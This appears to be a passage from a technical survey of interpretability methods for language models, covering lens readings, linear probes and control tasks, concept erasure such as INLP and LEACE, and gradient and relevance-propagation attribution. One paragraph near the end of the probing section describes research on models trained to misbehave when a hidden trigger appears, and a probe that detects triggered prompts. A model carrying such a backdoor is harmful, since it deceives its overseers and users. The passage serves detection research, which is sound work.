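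However, the J-lens also did worse on tokens one to five positions further ahead, which is harder to explain away. The experiment fitted the lens on only 30 sequences, and later 150, but Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens is unusually good on GPT-2, and the experiment didn't look for intermediate concepts. Two small models are limited evidence, but they give some reason not to assume that the J-lens works at every scale. The invited reviewer reports replicating the paper's core claims on a larger open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

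The GPT-2 experiment also shows that favouring common tokens can easily inflate a lens's score. At the earliest layer, the logit lens gave the right token a median rank of 43. Subtracting a bias towards frequent tokens, which was the same for every prompt, worsened this rank to 910. A version of the J-lens that kept only the largest 1% of its matrix scored best at seven layers, but across 60 prompts it had only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

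### Whether the model uses what a lens finds

To test whether the model uses a concept, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one J-lens direction for another and let the forward pass continue. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using the other lenses' directions worked less often. The J-lens has an advantage in this comparison because its directions are chosen for their effect on the output, but a general effect on the output wouldn't explain why the new answer was correct for an ant.

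Other swaps had no effect on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a switch of language. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that they had inserted. Only some of the tasks depended on the word, even though it appeared in the lens during all of them.

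The model can also track information in a form that the J-lens can't detect. While continuing text with lines of fixed width, it tracked their length well enough to break them at roughly the right column, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

In the "spider" experiment, swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the "spider" direction acts through later components rather than by containing part of the "8" direction itself. If so, direct attribution of "8" against "6" would give little credit to whatever wrote "spider", although the answer depended on it. Wang and colleagues found a similar arrangement in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, where some heads steer the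 name-copying heads away from the repeated name.

### When to trust these readings

In the last few layers, all three lenses agree, and their readings are reliable but provide little information beyond the model's output. In the middle layers, the J-lens and the logit lens are better guides to intermediate steps than the tuned lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens is useful from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, and anyone using it on another model should measure the range again. A reading deserves more confidence if the word is absent from both the prompt and the output, and if it disappears on control prompts that don't require it.

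The depth at which each intermediate value appears can provide another check on a lens. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranked 21 highest at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 at around 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the intermediate values affected the answer at the same depths.

An empty reading rules out much less than a near-zero attention weight does. The concept may have no single-token name, as with "prompt injection", or its effects may vary too much between contexts to show up in an average. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the first third of the model lacks concepts that it could put into words, or whether the J-lens fails to read them. They did find a change at about the same depth without using the lens. When they blended the input vectors for two countries, early activations shifted gradually with the mixture,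 but activations from about 38% of the depth onward switched abruptly from one country to the other.

Direct attribution gives the exact amount a component adds to the logit difference on a given prompt, as long as the scale stays fixed. A large term therefore identifies a component that writes towards the answer. A component with a term near zero may still belong in the explanation, because it may determine what later components write.

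## Training linear probes on activations

A lens can only translate an activation into tokens from the model's vocabulary. Many properties that interest researchers, such as whether a noun is the subject of its sentence, have no token of their own. Researchers look for such a property by training a linear probe to predict it from the activation.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, described the method for image classifiers, and it works the same way on transformers. One runs labelled inputs through the model, records the activation *h* at each layer, and fits a separate classifier for each layer:

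probe(*h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

*W* has one row for each possible label. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, so the model doesn't change. Researchers then test each probe on inputs held back from training and plot accuracy by layer.

Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on the layers of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. The probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99% on the input to 31% after the last block. Yet no layer can contain more information about the category than the photograph did. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of raw data. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would warn someone in time. Probe accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information, rather than how much of it there is.

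A jump in the probe's accuracy curve locates the layer where a property becomes linearly decodable at the chosen token position. The model may have computed the property earlier, in a form that a linear probe can't decode, or at another position from which an attention head copied it. Because the residual stream carries information forward, the curve also tends to stay high after the jump, even at layers that don't use the property.

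### A two-coordinate example

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates and that the label *y* is +1 or −1, equally often. Both coordinates carry the label, but the second is less noisy:

first = *y* + noise with standard deviation 1

second = *y* + noise with standard deviation 0.5

The model's later layers use only the first coordinate and output +1 when it is positive, which is correct 84% of the time. The best linear probe weights each coordinate by its signal divided by the variance of its noise. Its score is the first coordinate plus four times the second, and it is correct 99% of the time. The probe relies mostly on the second coordinate, which the later layers don't use, and its training can't correct this because the labels don't depend on which coordinate those layers use.

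| Change to the activation | Accuracy of a newly trained probe | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 84% |
| Second coordinate set to 0 | 84% | 84% |
| First coordinate set to 0 | 98% | 50% |

Only the last column shows which coordinate the model uses, and filling it in requires changing the activation. Real probes can go wrong in the same way. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that few of the features a truth probe weighted most were among those the model's answer was most sensitive to.

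### Random labels and selectivity

A probe with enough parameters and training data can also learn a task that has little to do with how the model represents language. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which tag goes with each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

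They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large one could have reached its score mostly by memorising. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, didn't reliably help.

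Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read, which would help a probe that memorises.

Some researchers dispute the design of these tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but would always have the same tag in the control task, which therefore rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. Activations contain the identity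 of the word, so a good score on random tags isn't entirely due to the probe, and low selectivity is a reason to suspect memorisation but doesn't prove it.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. A confident, correct probe makes the message short, but Bob needs the same probe to decode it.

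In the simpler of their two schemes, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. She and Bob each train an identical probe on those labels, and she uses it to encode the next 0.1%. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with larger and larger blocks until Bob has all the labels:

description length = *t* log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(next block of labels given its activations)

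Here *t* is the number of labels in the first block and *K* is the number of possible labels. The message is shorter when the probe learns the pattern from a few examples than when it has to memorise the words one by one.

Voita and Titov used a large probe with two hidden layers on ELMo for the same tagging tasks. ELMo's layer 0 holds each word's vector before the model adds any context.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
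|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Layer 0 seems to encode random tags better than real ones when judged by probe accuracy. But real tags have a shorter description length than random tags at every layer, and description length varied much less than accuracy across ten probe designs. It still doesn't show which layer represents parts of speech best, because the real tags take the fewest bits at layer 1, while the ratio of the random tags' description length to the real tags' is highest at layer 2.

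### Confounded probes

Neither control detects a probe that reads the wrong property if that property correlates with the label in the training data. If all the true statements in a dataset were about animals and all the false ones about cities, a probe for topic would look like a perfect probe for truth. It would pass both controls because it would be simple, learn from few examples, and do badly on random labels.

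Simple baselines reveal some of these cases. A probe for named entities in BERT reached 93.5%, but always guessing the most common label scores 86.1%. In the ELMo results, a probe on the layer 0 vectors scored 93.7% on parts of speech, so context added less than four points. For a probe trained on prompts, a comparable baseline is a classifier given only the prompt's length, its template or a list of its words.

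A stronger test uses data in which the property doesn't correlate with the features that usually accompany it. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the subject is singular but the noun nearest the verb is plural. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, trained probes on a subset of sentences in which the grammatical numbers of these two nouns were statistically independent, so that the probes would read the subject's number without relying on the nearest noun's.

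Such shortcuts still appear in work on current models. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sahoo and colleagues in which highly accurate probes exploited the task's format. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem with language models trained to answer questions about activations. These models may reconstruct the original prompt and infer the answer from it, and recent studies found this to be common.

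*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to control for one shortcut. Its probes predicted whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into the model. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only the position. One control shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, which kept the link between label and position but removed any other link between label and activation. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

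### Amnesic probing

Even a probe without shortcuts shows only that a property is decodable. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the property from the activation and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. If *w* is the direction that a probe reads, the removal subtracts the part of *h* that lies along it:

new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

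Removing one direction is rarely enough to remove all the information about a label. In the two-coordinate example, *w* is (1, 4), and a new probe trained after the subtraction still gets 77% right because other directions also carried information about the label. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, removes its directions, trains another on what remains, and repeats this until a probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

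They applied this to BERT's last layer. Each word was in BERT's input, so BERT only had to reproduce it, which it normally did 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Fine parts of speech | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
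| Coarse parts of speech | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entities | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Starts of phrases | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Ends of phrases | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the damage done by removing a property. Six properties are too few to establish much, and INLP removed very different numbers of directions for each. Even so, a probe could find phrase boundaries with about 84% accuracy, yet removing them at that layer did no harm. BERT may have used them in an earlier layer.

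Elazar and colleagues' results by layer matter more for localisation. Probes could read coarse parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer of BERT, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. When the researchers hid the words, so that BERT had to guess them from context, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the final layers. A researcher who chose the layer with the most accurate probe would have missed layer 3.

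### Complete and selective removal

These conclusions depend on the quality of the removal. If some of the property remains, the model may still use it, so unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the model ignores the property. If the removal also destroys other information, a drop in performance may be unrelated to the property. Researchers call removing all of the property completeness and removing nothing else selectivity. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" in a different sense. INLP has poor selectivity in the sense used here. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional vector, leaving only 30.

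*LEACE* (2023) proves that far less is necessary. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a property, as measured by any standard (convex) loss, if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. The reason is that a linear classifier's average score on a class equals its score on the class's average activation. To hide the property from every linear probe, one only has to make the averages equal, and the LEACE method finds the edit that does so with the smallest change to the activations. For two labels its formula reduces to:

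new *h* = *h* − *v* × (*w* · (*h* − mean)) / (*w* · *v*)

Here *v* is the difference between the two class averages, *w* is the direction of the best linear probe, and the mean is taken over all activations. In the two-coordinate example, *v* points along (1, 1), so LEACE subtracts (first + 4 × second)/5 from both coordinates. A new probe and the model then both score 50%. The test correctly shows that the model was using the label, but not which coordinate the model read it from.

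*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the BERT experiments with INLP, LEACE and mean projection, a simpler method that removes one direction per label. The table gives word accuracy after each removal, with accuracy after removing random directions in brackets.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
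|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 9% (5%) | 79% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| Fine parts of speech | 15% (5%) | 65% (94%) | 71% (94%) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73% (90%) | 87% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

With INLP, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property did in two of the three cases, so the drop isn't evidence that BERT uses the property. The newer methods passed this control every time. Their results confirm that all three properties matter, but removing grammatical relations lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of about 85. Fine-grained parts of speech now appear to matter more than grammatical relations, the reverse of the original order. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also added the correct labels back and trained the output layer to use them. Accuracy rose to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP had removed grammatical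 relations, so INLP had evidently destroyed other information as well.

The choice of erasure method can also change which layer appears most important. When *LEACE* repeated the test for coarse parts of speech layer by layer, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. The later peak is more credible because LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for INLP.

Even after LEACE equalizes the overall averages, differences can remain within subgroups, a problem that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) addresses. For example, gender might be undetectable across all biographies but still decodable among those of nurses. Later layers can also rebuild a property from whatever information remains after erasure. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers came within 6 to 13 points of their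 usual accuracy.

One way to measure how much a model depends on a property is to erase it at every layer in turn, fitting each edit on activations that the earlier edits have already changed. *LEACE* did this for parts of speech in Meta's LLaMA 7B, and the model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Random erasure left it at 0.69. An older linear method raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from using word frequencies alone. That method would have led researchers to overestimate how much the model depends on parts of speech.

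Canby and colleagues question whether removal is the right edit. They tested several methods on BERT's representation of whether a subject is singular or plural, using separately trained probes to measure how much of that property changed (completeness) and how much of the nearest noun's number survived (selectivity). In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation to the opposite label, so that "boy" becomes "boys", scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. One explanation is that every English noun has a number, so removal produces an off-distribution activation that doesn't correspond to any sentence. The probes weren't trained on such activations, which may have made removal look less complete than it was. Canby and colleagues didn't test LEACE. *Inference Time Causal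 Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied similar scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, where its own method reached full completeness and generally balanced completeness and selectivity better than AlterRep.

### What low accuracy shows

A linear probe can fail to find information that is present in the activations. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is whether they match. The average activation is (0, 0) for both labels, so a linear probe can only guess, and LEACE would leave the activations unchanged because there is no linear information to remove. But two ReLU neurons can recover the label. One outputs the sum of the coordinates when the sum is positive, the other outputs the negated sum when the sum is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. Their outputs add up to 2 if the coordinates match and 0 if they don't.

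Real models may store some properties nonlinearly. In Canby and colleagues' tests on BERT, edits based on nonlinear probes gave the best balance of completeness and selectivity in layers 1 to 9, and a linear edit was best only in layers 10 to 12. This result covers one property in one old model, but it suggests that when a linear probe fails in the early and middle layers, the property may still be there.

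A more powerful probe can find properties that a linear probe misses, but it may compute the property itself. A probe with unlimited capacity would do best on the model's input, which contains all the information available to later layers. The random-label control and description length are therefore more important when only a nonlinear probe succeeds. If a linear probe fails despite having enough data and the right token position, any later component that uses the property must first do some nonlinear processing to extract it.

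### When probing is informative

Linear probes take little compute to train. They are good for finding where a property becomes available to later components if they clearly beat the baselines, stay accurate on data that separates the property from its correlates, and show a stable pattern across layers when the random seed or data split changes. Differences of a point or two between layers are too small to rely on, as ELMo's two layers show.

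A probe gives only a candidate for where the model uses the property. Erasure can then test whether the model depends on the property at that layer, as long as erasing random directions does less damage and restoring the labels repairs most of the damage. If erasure changes nothing, the model may still have a second copy of the property elsewhere. Distributed alignment search instead chooses a direction by its effect on the output.

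For detection, it may not matter whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that developers had trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular year. The researchers computed the detector's direction from the difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to questions like whether it was doing something dangerous. The training examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, yet the detector separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, scoring over 0.99 where guessing scores 0.5. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the two groups of activations being so far apart that many directions would separate them. The result is useful for monitoring these particular models, but it does not show that the direction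 they used produces the misbehaviour.

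## Gradient-based attribution to inputs

Input attribution gives each token in the prompt a score for how much it contributed to the output, while lenses and probes read activations inside the model. Most methods compute these scores with backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. One forward and one backward pass can score every token in a long prompt, whereas removing tokens one at a time takes a forward pass for each.

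### Gradient times input

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one changes an input very slightly. In a language model the inputs are the tokens' starting vectors, so the gradient at a token is itself a vector, with one rate of change per entry. Ferrando and colleagues give two common ways to reduce it to a single score:

gradient score of token *i* = length of ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

gradient × input score of token *i* = (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ) · *x*ᵢ

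Here *f* is the output and *x*ᵢ is the token's starting vector. The first score measures sensitivity and the second estimates contribution. If *f* = 3*a* + 2*b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, the gradients are 3 and 2, so the output is more sensitive to *a*. Gradient × input gives 3 for *a* and 8 for *b*, so *b* contributes more. These two values add up to the output, 11.

The scores also depend on the choice of *f*. For the prompt "A report about the Impressionists", setting *f* to the logit difference between "has" and "have" limits the scores to whatever makes the model predict the singular verb over the plural.

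In a linear model, gradient × input is exact. Transformers aren't linear, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show what can go wrong with a function of one variable:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so *f* equals *x* up to *x* = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient × input, although moving *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. This effect, called saturation, also explains why a head that already attends strongly to "Mary" barely responds to small changes in its attention scores. An attention weight *s* changes at a rate of *s*(1 − *s*) with respect to its score, which is 0.25 when *s* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *s* is 0.99, so the gradient attributes little of the output to whatever made the score high.

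### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to add up gradients along a path instead of taking one at the end. The path is a straight line from a baseline input *x*′, meant to represent the absence of information, to the real input *x*. At a fraction *α* of the way, the input is *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′). By the chain rule, the output there changes at a rate of

d*f*/d*α* = Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

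Integrating both sides from *α* = 0 to *α* = 1 gives *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′) on the left and one term per input on the right. That term is the input's integrated gradient:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × average of ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ along the path

The scores therefore add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, a property called completeness. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in output.

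In practice, one averages the gradient at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Using a single point at the real input, with a baseline of zero, gives gradient × input.

The result depends on the baseline. In the same example, a baseline of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives 0. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros for every token, because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. But no word has that vector, and the points along the path aren't words either. The baseline can also be a counterfactual prompt. If the baseline for the Mary and John prompt differs only in the second name, every other token has *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′ = 0 and scores 0, so the whole attribution goes to the second name.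 With zeros as the baseline, the same prompt and model can give the other words large scores. Both sets of scores are correct, because each attributes the change in output from a different baseline.

Completeness also leaves open how to divide credit between inputs that work together. For example, suppose a function outputs the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each input's contribution over the possible orders of switching the inputs on, and gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these methods somewhat subjective. They also argued that a short list of desirable properties singles out integrated gradients, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the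 Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others had found counterexamples, and offers four replacement lists.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time, with a rule for each type of operation. The aim is conservation, which means that every layer's scores, called relevances, have the same total. If a neuron computes *z* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ and has relevance *R*, its inputs share *R* in proportion to what they added:

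*R*ᵢ = *R* × *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / (*z* + *ε*)

The small number *ε* prevents division by zero. A nonlinear function with one input, such as a neuron's activation function, passes its relevance back unchanged.

Transformers also contain normalisation and attention, which *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues) identifies as the main reasons why gradients give unreliable scores. Doubling every entry of a vector doesn't change its normalised version, so gradient × input, summed over the entries going into a normalisation layer, is almost zero. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of relevance lost at 99%. To avoid this, Ali and colleagues treat the scaling factor as a constant, as direct logit attribution does.

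CP-LRP also treats attention weights as constants, so it assigns all of a head's relevance to the vectors the head copies and none to whatever determined where the head attends. AttnLRP adds rules for assigning relevance to what determined the attention.

Suppose a head at "to" gives "Mary" an attention score of 1.1 and "John" a score of 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The head copies the number 4 from "Mary" and 0 from "John", so its output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. Suppose also that the layers above pass a relevance of 3 back to this output.

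1. The output is a sum, so each product gets what it added. All 3 goes to 0.75 × 4.
2. The two factors of a product share its relevance equally. The weight gets 1.5 and the copied value gets 1.5.
3. For softmax, the relevance of an attention score is the score × (its weight's relevance − its weight × the total relevance of all the weights). For "Mary" this is 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) ≈ 0.4, and for "John" it is 0. Softmax itself absorbs the other 1.1. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss on the grounds that softmax produces nonzero weights even when every score is zero.
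4. The score is a product of a query and a key, which get about 0.2 each.

| Where the relevance goes | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value copied from "Mary" | 3 | 1.5 |
| Key at "Mary" | 0 | 0.2 |
| Query at "to" | 0 | 0.2 |
| Absorbed by softmax | 0 | 1.1 |

The equal split in step 2 makes AttnLRP's scores depend on the order in which a network multiplies numbers, though the product is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product of 2, 3 and 4, where a network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first. The table adds the other methods for comparison, with a baseline of 0 for integrated gradients.

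| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient × input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Setting the number to 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to LRP in general because it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier versions for transformers ignored the encoding of token positions and so failed to conserve relevance.

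### Randomising the model

Attribution scores can look sensible even when they depend little on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in image classifiers, where attribution produces a map of important pixels. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network until it had memorised shuffled labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

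Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM. Their maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

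Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. The bird in the picture was still visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. But the signs of the scores had scrambled almost immediately, and the rank correlation with the original map was near zero unless the signs were ignored. The bird stays visible because both methods multiply by the input, so a black pixel scores zero whatever the network does. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this explanation, as it found that integrated gradients did respond to randomisation without the multiplication. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that LRP maps also kept the shape of a bird after much of the network had been randomised.

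According to *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), Yona and Greenfeld showed in 2021 that the outcome of these tests depends on the data distribution, so it can't be the only basis for ranking methods. The tests are also easy to pass, since any noise that depends on the weights would do so.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what one can infer from a score about how the model behaves near an input, for example whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

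- The attribution method is complete, and it is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfy both.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions with any given behaviour in that neighbourhood. Networks of ReLU neurons of moderate size qualify.

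Under these assumptions, no rule that uses the score to decide between two behaviours is guaranteed to beat guessing. In the worst case, such a rule is no more likely to report a behaviour when the model has it than when it doesn't.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the input is 2 and the baseline is 0. One model computes *x*/2, and another computes *x* up to 1.5 and 3 − *x* after that. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models, even though near *x* = 2 the first model's output rises with *x* and the second's falls. The proof builds such pairs for any two behaviours, and linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

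The theorem therefore rules out two common readings of a score, unless we know more about the model. A positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. The scores still add up to the total change in output from the baseline. The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they aren't complete, and for small enough changes they do show whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

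Attribution methods might work better on trained networks than on the proof's examples, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. The tests didn't include language models.

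Their alternative is to run the model many times on altered inputs. In one example, checking ten features for a small effect takes about 20,000 runs. Text can require far fewer, because the question is often what would happen if one particular word were different, and a single forward pass is enough to find out. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related theorem, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

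### Deleting the highest-scoring tokens

The usual test of faithfulness is to remove or mask the highest-scoring tokens and see how quickly the model's confidence in its answer drops. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests because the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, and confidence could drop for that reason alone. The problem is at least as bad for text, where removing a few words can leave something that isn't a sentence.

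Achtibat and colleagues used a version that partly addresses the objection. They replaced tokens in two orders, highest score first and lowest score first, and measured the area between the two confidence curves. Both orders produce unnatural inputs, so the effect of unnaturalness should mostly cancel out, and random scores do come out near zero. The table gives the results for LLaMA 2 7B on classifying film reviews and predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles.

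| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Attention weights combined across layers, multiplied by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Deleting words in a different way can reverse the ranking of the methods. You et al. removed one word at a time from film reviews and compared the effects on BERT with the attribution scores. CP-LRP agreed with these effects better than AttnLRP did, and ignoring the softmax step helped most in the middle and late layers. Neither deletion test is clearly the correct one. If a review calls a film both "excellent" and "wonderful", removing either word alone may have little effect, while removing both changes the prediction.

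### Which methods do best on language models

Some tests avoid deletion by using a task where the relevant word is known. In "The officers that love the skater smile", the verb must agree with "officers". Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, collected about 29,000 natural sentences of this kind and attributed the logit difference between the singular and plural verb. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

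| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| CP-LRP | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit splits the logit among the heads and MLP blocks, then traces the heads' shares back through attention to the tokens. It was also best on the larger GPT-2 XL, and AttnLRP was also best on Llama 3.2 3B. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the best method differs between model families. Gradient × input did little better than chance on GPT-2 and only somewhat better on Llama. The test assumes that when a model picks the right verb, it does so because of the subject, which is plausible but not certain for each sentence.

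Later evaluations mostly favour LRP as well. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 mistakes by language models and masked the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 2.0 with CP-LRP. Both worked every time, whereas plain gradients failed in some cases. In *DMDIntel* (2026), integrated gradients was good at finding explicit slurs in hate speech, and masking those slurs sharply lowered accuracy, but the method missed words that mattered because of their context.

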